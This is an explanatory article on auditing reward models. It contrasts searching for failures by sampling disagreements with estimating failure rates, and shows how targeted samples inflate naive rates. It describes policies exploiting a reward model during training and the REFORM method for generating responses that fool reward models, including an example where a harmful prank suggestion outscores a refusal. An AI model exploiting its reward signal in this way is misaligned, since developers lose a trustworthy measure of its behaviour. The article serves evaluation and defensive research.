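# Finding reward-model failures versus estimating reward-model failure rates

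## What a reward-model audit is and the two questions it can answer

A reward model scores the responses of another model, usually a chatbot. It learns to do this from preference judgments, in which someone decides which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers use the scores to train the chatbot or to choose among its draft answers. An audit of a reward model compares its scores with the judgment of people who know the subject, such as lawyers for legal answers. Their time is expensive, so they review only a small part of the material. An auditor can use that time to find errors or to measure how common errors are. These two goals need different samples, because a sample chosen to turn up errors greatly overstates how common they are.

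### From lay preferences to a score

The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers. They then collect comparisons between pairs of responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, while a penalty keeps it from drifting too far from its starting point.

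Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to one prompt. The probability that an annotator prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A two-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them. This means a single score can't be right or wrong, and an audit has to work with pairs of responses.

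Most of the recorded preferences are lay labels, meaning judgments by annotators who are not experts in the subject. Jha (2026) notes in *Whose Gold?* that preference data for openly released models typically comes from paid crowdworkers rather than screened experts. But start-ups now pay white-collar professionals to teach models their jobs, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Not all preferences come from people. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) was trained on 82,000 pairs, about 50,000 of them from two public human-annotated collections. Its developers made further pairs by having a stronger language model write bad answers and a weaker one write good answers.

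A lay annotator's label is good enough for many comparisons. In an example from Liu and colleagues, one model says the president of South Africa is Jacob Zuma and another says Cyril Ramaphosa. An annotator doesn't need a degree to judge between them. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its legal benchmark with a question about which Act introduced cyberstalking offences. One answer names the Crimes (Stalking) Act 2003 and the other the Crimes Amendment Act 2001. Both are a single confident sentence, and an annotator without the legal sources has no basis for choosing between them.

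Labels from lay annotators are also noisy. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, in which an AI arbitrator rejected the human label on 18.4% of randomly drawn test pairs. That rate is uncertain because the audit used three arbitrators, and any two of them agreed on only 60% to 68% of pairs.

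Collecting more labels from non-experts may not help. Reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, according to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), and a weaker rater is a poor check on a stronger one. The audit therefore uses expert labels, which are preference judgments by domain experts, as its reference.

### A failure rate belongs to a pool

A failure is a response pair in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response the expert judges worse. The pool is the full, listed set of response pairs that the audit draws conclusions about. The failure rate is the share of pairs in the pool that are failures. A pair the expert calls a tie can't be a failure, but it still counts in the total.

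A reward model's failure rate depends on the response pairs used to measure it, and changing the pairs often changes the rate by a lot. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) therefore always defines accuracy with respect to a particular distribution of response pairs.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that leading reward models scored 20 or more points lower on its new benchmark than on the previous one. Some of that drop comes from the format. Models pick the better of two responses on the old benchmark, where guessing earns 50%, but usually pick the best of four on the new one, where guessing earns 25%. If its errors were independent, a model that gets each two-way comparison right 90% of the time would pick the best of four 73% of the time. The content of the prompts also affects scores. The top model on the new benchmark scored 96.7% on safety prompts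 and 66.3% on prompts with a precise instruction, such as to answer without the letter u.

Pairs from everyday chatbot use show a similar spread. *DualEval* (2026) checked a public reward model against human verdicts on prompts from a chatbot arena. The model picked the response humans preferred in 71% of 120 maths pairs and 57% of 195 coding pairs. Franzone and colleagues tested 14 open language models and some specialist reward models on pairs that test whether an answer sticks to the supplied documents. The lowest scores were barely above chance.

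A reward model can become less accurate once a policy trains against it, because training reinforces any response that scores too high. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show this in a small simulated task in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The reward model starts out accurate on pairs from the initial policy and quickly loses accuracy as the policy moves away. In a summarisation experiment, they then refitted the reward model, giving more weight to old pairs that the current policy would be more likely to produce. The policy's win rate over reference summaries was 73.6%, compared with 62.9% under standard training, as judged by a larger reward model instead of human readers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same problem in a full training run, in which the first recipe peaked early and then collapsed as the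 policy exploited its reward model.

Collapse isn't inevitable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) logged the true correctness of all 25,600 answers in each training run and found that the average value of its new reward never rose above the policy's actual accuracy. Establishing this required labels on the policy's own answers rather than a fixed benchmark.

Choosing the best of several drafts shifts the pool of responses even without training. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, note that when a system draws 64 drafts and keeps the top scorer, about half of its picks come from above the 99th percentile of scores. An average over ordinary pairs includes few responses from that region. In real data they found that failures of this kind were rare and all in code generation, so the problem is narrower than one would expect from the arithmetic.

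An auditor therefore has to define the pool first by specifying the prompts, the model that wrote the responses, and that model's stage of training. A 5% failure rate on last year's benchmark pairs is weak evidence of how often the reward model fails on outputs from this week's policy.

### Which pairs, or what share?

An auditor with a pool of pairs and some expert labels can ask which pairs the reward model gets wrong and why, or what share of the pool it gets wrong.

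People who ask "which pairs, and why" usually want to fix something. Beam's developers, for instance, knew that their reward model scored longer responses higher, so they subtracted a length penalty from the reward. For this purpose, a few clear examples are nearly as useful as fifty, and they don't have to be typical. A search works well when it finds many failures per expert label and the failures differ from one another, since forty failures caused by the same bias toward long answers amount to one discovery.

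The share matters to someone who must decide whether to use the reward model at all, or whether the new version is better than the old. For this purpose, an audit that finds only three failures may be excellent, provided its estimate is close to the pool's true rate and has a well-calibrated confidence interval. If an auditor repeated the whole audit a hundred times, about 95 of the resulting 95% intervals should contain the true rate. Small samples produce wide intervals. For example, the legal benchmark of Franzone and colleagues has 156 test pairs, so an accuracy of 62% has an uncertainty of seven or eight points either way.

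Software engineers have argued over the same choice for decades. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, contrast "debug testing", which looks for bugs, with "operational testing", which draws test inputs at random from the distribution expected in real use. Debug testing may find more bugs, but it yields no defensible estimate of how reliable the program is. It can also be less effective at improving the program. In one of their worked cases, a program has one large bug, which causes a failure on 1% of inputs in use, and five small ones at 0.1% each. Six well-aimed tests, with a 50% chance of hitting each small bug, find at least one bug with probability 97%, against 9% for six random tests. But the chance of reducing the total failure rate from 1.5% to 1% or less by fixing the bugs found is 4% with the aimed tests and 6% with the random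 ones, because the aimed tests mostly find bugs that add little to the failure rate. If the aimed tests were certain to hit every small bug, they would reach the target every time, so Frankl and colleagues do not conclude that either method is better in general.

### When the experts disagree

So far we have treated the expert label as the truth, but experts make mistakes. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), which proposes a way to audit datasets with few expert checks, acknowledges this limitation in its own reference labels. How much this matters depends on how often experts disagree with lay annotators and with each other.

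Jha measured both on MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 response pairs from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair on a five-point scale. *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses the same dataset, describes the experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. When two annotators disagree, the "majority" depends on the analyst's tie-breaking rule, so Jha kept only the 2,885 pairs (27.6%) on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The experts and the crowdworkers preferred opposite responses on 9.2% of these pairs, or about 265. They differed on 23.6% when ties were counted as a verdict.

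A reward model that had learned the crowd's preferences perfectly would still fail, by the experts' judgment, on at least 9.2% of those pairs. Jha calls the figure a floor because pairs on which both groups are unanimous are presumably the easier ones. That is plausible, but the figure depends heavily on how splits are treated, ranging from 2.5% to 29.8% across the five conventions Jha tried. The 2.5% comes from the same annotations but counts every split group as a tie, so the same 265 or so reversals are divided by all 10,461 pairs instead of 2,885.

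Experts disagreed with each other far more often. The two experts on a given pair differed 50.1% of the time, counting splits between a winner and a tie as well as flat contradictions. Limiting an audit to lopsided match-ups wouldn't avoid the problem. When Jha grouped the pairs by the difference in quality between the two competing models, expert and crowd majorities diverged 48% to 51% of the time in every group. Both sets of labels produced the same overall ranking of the six models, because differences in opposite directions largely cancel in an average. That helps little when searching for failures, which requires relying on individual labels. Judges, meaning language models asked which of two responses is better, can't replace the experts, because all three that Jha tested agreed with the crowd more than with the experts, by roughly 4 to 7 percentage points.

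Annotators often disagree outside MultiPref too. For *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), three meteorologists labelled the same 100 claims from weather reports. Each pair agreed on only 46% to 57% of the claims, though most disagreements involved the neutral label. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), expert reviewers agreed on 61% of pairwise comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance.

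So before the labels come in, an audit needs a rule for pairs on which experts disagree. The auditor can pay for a third opinion, but this uses up the budget quickly. If half of all pairs split, as on MultiPref, two experts plus a tie-breaker where needed average 2.5 labels per pair, so 400 labels cover 160 pairs. The auditor can instead drop split pairs, which limits the audit to questions on which experts agree. It is more informative to keep them as a separate category and report how many there are. The auditor can also buy just one label per pair and accept it, but the failure rate then measures conflict with a single expert's opinion rather than with a settled answer.

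### A pool of 10,000 pairs

In an invented example, a pool holds 10,000 response pairs, each with lay labels, reward-model scores and verdicts from several judges. These signals agree on the better response in most pairs and conflict in some. One expert label settles which response is better in each pair.

| Group | Pairs | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All signals agree | 8,000 | 2% | 160 |
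| Some conflict | 1,500 | 12% | 180 |
| Strong conflict | 500 | 40% | 200 |
| Whole pool | 10,000 | 5.4% | 540 |

The auditor has a budget for 400 expert labels, enough for 4% of the pool, and knows how many pairs are in each group but not how many failures. Labeling pairs at random from the whole pool would find about 22 failures. Labeling only pairs in strong conflict would find about 160, which anyone trying to repair the reward model would prefer. But the 40% failure rate applies only to the 500 pairs in strong conflict. A search guided by conflict would also miss three in ten of the pool's failures, which are among the 8,000 pairs on which every signal agrees.

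## Finding failures by sampling where labels, reward models and judges disagree

To find those 160 failures, the auditor first identifies the 500 pairs in strong conflict, which takes no expert time. The auditor runs the reward model and the judges over the whole pool, ranks the pairs by the size of the disagreement, and removes some of the top-ranked pairs so that those left aren't all one type of error. Experts then judge the remaining pairs without knowing which response the reward model preferred. Finally, the auditor groups the confirmed failures by cause.

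People have long used the same idea to clean datasets. *Confident Learning* (2019) ranked suspect labels in image datasets by a margin computed from a classifier's predicted probabilities, and found obvious errors in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that most researchers had assumed was error-free. Maximum-discrepancy competitions compare models in a similar way, by testing them on the inputs on which they disagree most.

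### Three measures of disagreement

The simplest signal compares the reward model with the lay label. Call the response that the lay annotator preferred A and the other one B. Then

conflict with the lay label = max(0, r(B) − r(A))

The signal is zero where the reward model and the annotator agree, and it grows as the reward model more strongly prefers the response the annotator rejected. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) scored public preference datasets with an independent reward model and found that the rejected response got the higher score in a non-negligible number of pairs. Pairs of code answers had fewer of these conflicts, possibly because a syntax error or a missing feature is hard to overlook.

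A larger gap between the reward model's scores and the label doesn't always make a reward-model failure more likely, though. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had a language model label a preference dataset, trained a reward model on those labels, and ranked every pair by how strongly the scores supported its label. Labels agreed with human preferences less often towards the bottom of the ranking. At the very bottom, where the scores contradicted the labels most strongly, the labels were so likely to be wrong that the system flipped them, and human annotation started somewhat higher up. The method matched the quality of fully human-labelled data with 6% to 7% of the annotation effort. In an audit, a wrong label like this is a case where the reward model was right. An auditor who starts with the largest gap and works down may therefore use the first expert labels on the annotators'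 mistakes, and would do better to sample across the whole range of conflicts.

Reward models can also disagree with each other. Suppose the auditor has K of them, trained on different data or from different random starting points. Let p_k be the chance of winning that model k's scores give A under the Bradley–Terry formula, and p̄ the average over all K models. Then

ensemble spread = (1/K) × Σ (p_k − p̄)²

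Five models that give A chances of 90%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 30% have a variance of 0.052, while five that all give it 90% have a variance of zero. The method assumes that models trained for the same task will agree where their data determined the answer and disagree where it didn't.

The formula uses probabilities because only the gap between two scores is meaningful. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, point out that a spread in raw scores may therefore reflect only different offsets between equivalent models. They built a single model instead of an ensemble, and it estimates its own uncertainty, partly from how far a pair lies from its training data. On two benchmarks, the model's accuracy fell as this uncertainty rose. Sending the most uncertain pairs to a strong judge also improved accuracy more than sending the same number of randomly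 chosen pairs.

An ensemble can also require little extra compute. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) attached ten small scoring layers, with 20,480 trainable parameters in total, to one shared language model. Their scores still differed meaningfully, even though all ten layers were trained on the same data.

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) tests how well the spread predicts errors. The researchers trained five preference models, which read both responses together and return a probability directly, and tested them on 37,614 comparisons with new prompts. The ensemble's average prediction was wrong in 40.6% of the tenth of comparisons with the largest spread, compared with 24.3% overall and 8% in the tenth with the smallest spread. Predictions were counted as wrong when they disagreed with a language model's verdict, which may differ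 from an expert's.

The remaining signal is a split vote among judges. If a share q of the judges prefers A, then

vote split = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

The vote split is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even one. With six judges, a 5–1 vote scores 0.65 and a 4–2 vote scores 0.92. If all six judges prefer the response that the reward model scores lower, the vote split is 0, even though the pair is a strong candidate for a reward-model failure. The auditor should therefore also record the share of judges that disagree with the reward model.

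*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) found that keeping only the most accurate judges on a panel can make it harder to know how far to trust a verdict, because a weak judge's dissent often marks a difficult item. On RewardBench 2, a panel of all 174 available reward models gave better-calibrated probabilities than the five most accurate ones. However, the comparison used a few hundred or more pairs with known answers to learn how much weight to give each judge, and an auditor starting a search has no such pairs.

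### From the ranking to the experts' verdicts

The signals have different scales, so adding them up makes little sense. One workable rule is to set a threshold for each signal and count how many a pair exceeds. In the worked example, pairs that exceed none could go in the group where all signals agree, pairs that exceed one in the group with some conflict, and the rest in the group with strong conflict.

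A list ranked this way tends to be repetitive, since whatever causes one reward-model error will probably cause others. Pairs with nearly the same text are easy to spot and drop, but it's harder to catch pairs on unrelated topics that share a cause, such as a long answer scoring higher than a better short one. The auditor can limit how many pairs come from one topic, or in how many the longer response scores higher. Labelling in batches also helps, because the auditor can then skip pairs explained by a cause found in the first batch.

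He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, built this kind of variety into their selection. They classified what maths tutors say in transcripts, using 29 labels for teaching moves. Six language models from different companies labelled 6,595 utterances. For each of twelve labels, the researchers then picked ten disputed utterances, always taking the one that added the most rival labels not yet on the list and using the vote split only to break ties. Using models from different companies mattered because an earlier attempt to get varied opinions, by giving models the personas of individual experts, had produced little variation.

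The two experts saw neither the models' labels nor the label that had put an utterance on the list. Experts in a reward-model audit likewise shouldn't see the scores, the lay label or the judges' votes, and they should see the two responses in random order. It's also sensible to mix in some pairs on which all signals agree, because experts who know that every pair is contested may start looking for reasons to overturn the obvious answer.

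He and colleagues used 120 such labels, which took each expert about three hours. A language model revised the labelling instructions based on the labels and the experts' written reasons. With the revised instructions, language models matched the experts on 64.9% of 4,032 other utterances, compared with 57.8% under instructions that the experts had refined over six months. However, the experts had already learned the material during those six months, before they began the three hours of labelling. The study also didn't test labelling randomly chosen utterances, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from targeting disagreement.

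An audit should record whether the expert who reviews a contested pair rejects the reward model's choice, supports it, or can't decide. Only a rejection counts as a reward-model failure, but support points to a bad lay label and indecision points to an unclear question. For items where two judges had both contradicted a benchmark's label, *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) similarly recorded whether the human verdict confirmed the label, confirmed the judges, or was indecisive.

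Auditors usually start grouping failures by cause by reading them, but software can suggest possible causes. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated possible explanations for one reward model's scores on 50 response pairs, then filtered the explanations with counterfactual tests. Six candidate biases remained, including biases toward redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. An auditor can test a suspected cause in a similar way, by changing only that feature of a response and scoring it again. If cutting the padding from a bad answer reverses the ranking, padding is a good explanation of the failure.

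### How much the search gains

Write F for "the pair is a failure" and D for "the pair is in strong conflict". Bayes' rule gives the failure rate among the pairs in conflict:

P(F given D) = P(D given F) × P(F) / P(D)

Dividing both sides by P(F), the failure rate in the whole pool, gives the gain over random sampling:

gain = P(F given D) / P(F) = P(D given F) / P(D)

In the worked example, 200 of the 540 failures are in strong conflict, so P(D given F) is 37%. Only 5% of all pairs are in strong conflict, so the gain is 37% divided by 5%, or about 7.4. The yield, meaning failures found per expert label, is therefore 40% among pairs in strong conflict, compared with 5.4% among all pairs. At those rates, 400 labels find about 160 failures in the strong-conflict pairs, compared with about 22 in a random sample of all pairs.

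A good signal therefore flags many of the failures but few pairs overall. Flagging 5% of pairs at random would catch 5% of the failures, and flagging every pair would catch all of them, but both would have a useless gain of 1.

The gain also shrinks as the search continues. After 500 labels, the auditor has labeled all the strong conflicts, and the next-best group yields only 0.12 failures per label. With 1,000 labels, the auditor would find about 260 failures, compared with 54 from random sampling, so the gain would fall to 4.8.

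Gains in real data seem to be lower than in this invented pool. In Formenti and colleagues' most contested tenth, the error rate was 40.6%, compared with 24.3% overall, a gain of about 1.7. The gain was low partly because their models were wrong so often, as no signal can multiply an error rate of 24.3% by more than about four. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) may be a better comparison. It reviewed all 40,000 test pages in a collection of scanned documents and found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of them. When eleven classifiers each flagged suspicious labels, 39.7% to 57.1% of the flagged labels were wrong, a gain of roughly 3.4 to 4.8. These were errors in labels rather than in a reward model, but few datasets have been reviewed completely enough to measure how well a search works.

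When the aim is to remove most errors rather than collect a few, choosing which cases to review first can save a lot of work but still leave many cases to check. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), clinicians corrected a language model's decisions about patients' courses of treatment until no more than 5% were wrong. They had to check 81.9% of patients when reviewing them in random order, 62.2% when starting with the cases where the model stated the least confidence, and 44.6% when using the study's own selection rule.

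### Errors that every signal shares

In the worked example, sampling only disagreements misses the 160 failures on which every signal agrees. Finding these failures directly is slow, because an expert would have to read about 50 pairs on which the signals agree to find one. The proportion missed can be far higher in practice. In the document collection, the flagged pages contained only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels, depending on the classifier.

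The obvious remedy is to add more judges, in the hope that at least one will object. This works less well than it should, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the problem with a formula from survey statistics. If n judges' errors have an average correlation ρ, the panel carries about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

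independent judges. Their main panel of ten had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes it worth about 3.5 judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) got an even lower figure, 2.18, for a panel of nine. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 items, or 5.1% of the test. Had their errors been independent, one would expect fewer than one such item.

Better judges still share many of their errors. Hossain and colleagues tested three leading models from different companies, each 91% to 93% accurate on a set of preference pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Switching to a different kind of judge may not fix this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that their errors largely coincided. Mixing strong and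 weak models did help in Hossain and colleagues' tests. Six leading models were worth 1.88 independent judges, and adding five small open models raised the figure to 3.83. This fits Li's case for keeping weak judges on the panel.

Reward models share errors too. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) sampled 50 benchmark tasks from those that its ten best reward models most often got wrong. Three annotators labelled the tasks afresh, and their majority verdict agreed with the benchmark 98% of the time, so the errors were the models' rather than the benchmark's. An ensemble of those ten models would show little spread on a pair that all of them misjudge, so only the conflict with a correct label would reveal the failure.

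Lay labels can't always do that. When a question needs expertise, the annotator may make the same mistake as the reward model, which learned from similar annotators. The judges are then a weak safeguard because, as Jha found, they lean towards the crowd's labels. Refining these signals can't reveal an error that affects none of them. To find such errors, the auditor has to send experts some pairs that nothing has flagged, though most of those labels will find no failure.

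### Pairs with no settled answer

Disagreement may also mean that the question has no clear answer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of reward models, reports repeatedly encountering pairs so ambiguous or subjective that even trained annotators couldn't confidently say which response was better. A search for disagreement will collect such pairs.

In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), four people compared corrected versions of sentences, using 50 pairs on which three judges had been unanimous and 50 on which they had split 2–1. The people reached a consensus on 62% of the unanimous pairs but only 38% of the split ones. Where there was a consensus, the judges' majority matched it 77.4% of the time on unanimous pairs and 57.9% on split pairs. The judges were therefore much less reliable on split pairs, as the theory of disagreement sampling predicts.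 But the split pairs contained only 8 clear errors, compared with 7 among the unanimous pairs, because people reached a consensus on so few of the split ones. The sample is small and concerns grammar, but it suggests that a split vote shouldn't be the only signal used to find failures.

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tries to separate the two kinds of disagreement. If experts would split evenly on an item, more labels won't make them agree. That is aleatoric uncertainty. If the judge simply doesn't know what the experts would say, more labels do help, and that is epistemic uncertainty. A natural way to choose items for experts is to rank them by total uncertainty about the next label, but this total is the sum of the two:

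total uncertainty = expected disagreement among experts + the judge's ignorance

In Lail's method, the judge predicts how a group of experts would divide their labels on an item. The method counts this prediction as a set number of real labels, say five, and adds any real labels the item already has. Suppose the judge predicts an even split between two answers for an item with no real labels. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, of which 0.13 bits are ignorance. Suppose a second item has the same prediction but also has ten expert labels, divided five to five. Its total uncertainty is still 1 bit, but only 0.05 bits are ignorance, because the labels are good evidence that the experts really are divided. The two items tie when ranked by total uncertainty, but ranking by ignorance sends the unlabeled one to the experts first.

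Lail tested this on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labelled each of 3,113 sentence pairs according to whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Each pair started with between zero and ten known labels, and each method chose a tenth of the pairs for further labelling. Lail scored the methods by how much closer they brought the estimated division of opinion to the true one. Ranking by the judge's ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, while ranking by total uncertainty removed 8.2, so ranking by ignorance removed 83% more error with the same number of expert labels.

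However, labelling the items with the fewest labels first, a rule that needs no model, removed 14.3 units. Lail explains that it came so close because the judge was about equally unfamiliar with every item, so only the number of existing labels distinguished them. At the start of an audit, no pair has any expert labels, so the fewest-labels rule can't choose between them. The auditor would need the other half of the method, which estimates how familiar the judge is with each item, but ChaosNLI didn't really test that half.

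Asking the judge how confident it is is not an adequate substitute. In another of Lail's experiments, the judge predicted the rolls of 500 weighted dice from written descriptions. Its stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information, but fell below 1 when the description contained a weak hint. The judge's actual error was almost the same in both cases.

### Writing failures instead of finding them

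The methods so far search only existing pairs. An auditor can also generate new responses designed to fool the reward model. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) do this in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* with a method called REFORM, which uses the reward model's own scores to guide generation.

A language model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time. To produce a good response with an undeservedly low score, REFORM starts with a model trained to give good responses. At each step it takes the five most probable next tokens and picks the one that makes the reward model's score for the text so far as low as possible:

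next token = the token t, among the top five, with the lowest r(prompt, text so far + t)

Another term in the formula is meant to keep the text fluent. The finished response should still be good, even if its score is low, because every candidate token comes from a well-behaved model. To produce bad responses with high scores, REFORM instead starts with a model trained on flipped preferences and picks the tokens that raise the score.

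*Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes a prompt asking what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. The reward model gave 0.73 to a response that suggested crushed vitamin capsules and said they might cause an allergic reaction, and −3.56 to a garbled, misspelt refusal. On two public datasets about harmful requests, REFORM found more underrated good responses than random edits or prompts based on a list of suspected biases. It was less thorough at finding overrated bad responses. Considering ten or more candidate tokens instead of five uncovered more of these but made the text harder to read.

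Pathmanathan and Huang then added corrected examples to the training data and retrained the reward model. In the published version, robustness to distortions of the responses improved by 35% to 45% on average. In the earlier version's tests, accuracy on ordinary pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. The method supplies examples without explaining them, so someone still has to work out the causes. A language model also checked whether the "good" responses were still good, and an expert might find the reward model's score for that garbled refusal reasonable.

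Formenti and colleagues also generate test cases. They train one language model to write responses on which an ensemble of preference models will disagree, and another to write responses that resist this. The training raised the share of all generated comparisons that combined high disagreement with a wrong prediction from 4.4% to 9.6%. But an auditor pays for expert labels and gets generated text almost for free, so the number of errors found per label matters more. An auditor would have found slightly more errors per label by using the untrained models and not selecting for disagreement, since 34.3% of all their comparisons were errors, compared with 29.7% of the trained models' high-disagreement comparisons.

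Generating failures can't tell us how common they are, however many it finds. When an auditor draws pairs from a fixed list, every pair has a selection probability, which is its chance of going to an expert and is set before the draw. A response written by REFORM was never on the list. The probability that REFORM produces it depends on the decoding settings and has no known relation to how often the chatbot would write something similar. If REFORM succeeds on 60 prompts out of 100, the 60% is REFORM's success rate, not the reward model's failure rate. However, if a generated case suggests that misspelt refusals score too low, the auditor can then search the 10,000 pairs for misspelt refusals.

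## How far the naive rate overstates the failure rate

In the worked example, an auditor who uses all 400 labels on strong conflicts finds about 160 failures. The naive rate, which is failures found divided by pairs labelled, is then 40%, while the true failure rate is 5.4%.

### Where the bias comes from

Let π be a pair's selection probability, and let y be 1 if the pair is a failure and 0 if it isn't. Adding up π over the pool gives the number of pairs the auditor can expect to label, and adding up π × y gives the number of failures to expect among them. In a large sample the naive rate therefore settles near

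naive rate ≈ mean(π × y) / mean(π)

The covariance of π and y is mean(π × y) − mean(π) × mean(y), and mean(y) is the true failure rate. Substituting gives

naive rate ≈ true failure rate + Cov(π, y) / mean(π)

The last term is the bias. It is zero in a simple random sample, where every pair has the same chance of reaching an expert. It is positive whenever disagreement sampling works, because failures are then more likely than other pairs to reach an expert.

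In the search above, 500 pairs have a selection probability of 0.8 and the rest have a probability of 0, so the mean selection probability is 0.04. The mean of π × y is 0.8 × 200 / 10,000, or 0.016. The covariance is therefore 0.016 − 0.04 × 0.054 = 0.01384, and dividing it by 0.04 gives a bias of 34.6 percentage points.

Spreading the labels over all three groups reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose the auditor labels 100 pairs on which all signals agree, 100 with some conflict and 200 in strong conflict. The expected failures are 2, 12 and 80, so the naive rate is 94 out of 400, or 23.5%. The covariance is now 0.00724 and the bias is 18.1 percentage points.

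| Where the 400 labels go | Expected failures | Naive rate | Bias in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random pairs from the whole pool | 22 | 5.4% | 0 |
| Strong conflict only | 160 | 40% | +34.6 |
| 100, 100 and 200 from the three groups | 94 | 23.5% | +18.1 |
| Only pairs on which all signals agree | 8 | 2% | −3.4 |

For the search of strong conflicts, the naive rate is 7.4 times the true rate, the same as the gain over random sampling calculated earlier. These two ratios are always equal, so the naive rate overstates the failure rate more when the search is better. The gains measured in real data therefore mean that the naive rate would be about 1.7 to 4.8 times the true rate.

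### Why more labels don't help

If the auditor doubles the budget and labels 200, 200 and 400 pairs, the naive rate is still 23.5%. Every selection probability doubles, so the covariance and the mean also double and their ratio stays the same. The 95% confidence interval from the usual formula is still centered on this overestimate, but it narrows from 19.3% to 27.7% with 400 labels to 20.6% to 26.4% with 800, which makes the estimate look more precise.

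An estimate of the failure rate from n random pairs has a typical (root-mean-square) error of √(0.054 × 0.946 / n), which is 22.6 percentage points for one pair and 16.0 for two. The 400 targeted labels miss by about 18 points every time, so they estimate the failure rate less accurately than two random labels typically would. Even two random labels are nearly useless, because both will usually be non-failures and give an estimate of 0%.

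Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, calls this the "big data paradox": "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Meng starts from the same covariance formula, with a record of who actually ended up in the sample in place of the selection probabilities, and rewrites the error as a product of three terms:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity of interest, and ρ is the correlation between that quantity and being in the sample. For the 100, 100 and 200 labels, ρ is about 0.16. Far smaller correlations make estimates much less accurate in large populations. In a survey on the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 for reporting a vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, an estimate based on answers from 1% of eligible voters,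 or 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

The 2024 election showed a similar pattern. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found that errors in Trump's vote share exceeded ten standard deviations in the states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas, but stayed within the confidence intervals in Vermont and Wyoming, where the samples were small.

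*Big data, big problems* (2021) objects that Meng's correlation ignores every source of survey error except sampling bias. The objection is fair, and it applies to audits too. The formula treats each recorded label as correct, so any mistakes the experts make add error beyond the bias it describes.

In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) tested the effect on data much closer to a reward-model audit. They used PRISM, a dataset in which people talked to language models, rated every response from 1 to 100 and chose which response to continue from. Because all 68,371 responses have a rating, the researchers could compare any sample's average with the true average. They drew samples in which rejected responses were about twice as likely to appear as chosen ones, then averaged the ratings as if every response had been equally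 likely to appear. People rated the chosen responses 81.7 on average and the others 54.1, so the sample averages understated users' satisfaction.

When the researchers sampled 5% of the responses, the correlation between a response's rating and its inclusion in the sample was only about 0.03, yet the bias persisted as they added labels. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true average far less than 95% of the time. In the worked example, the correlation is about five times as strong at a similar sampling rate.

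Kawano and colleagues argue that a judge's predictions for the unlabelled responses can't correct the estimate unless the analyst also accounts for how the responses were sampled, because the judge's errors on the sampled responses aren't typical of its errors on the rest. Their judge's scores reflected little of the difference that drove the bias. It scored chosen responses about 5 points above rejected ones, while the users' ratings differed by about 28.

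An auditor also can't detect the bias by studying the labelled pairs more closely, because they don't show how the pairs left out differ. An auditor who recorded each pair's selection probability can correct the rate by using those probabilities to weight the labels.

### A competition with an average score of 50%

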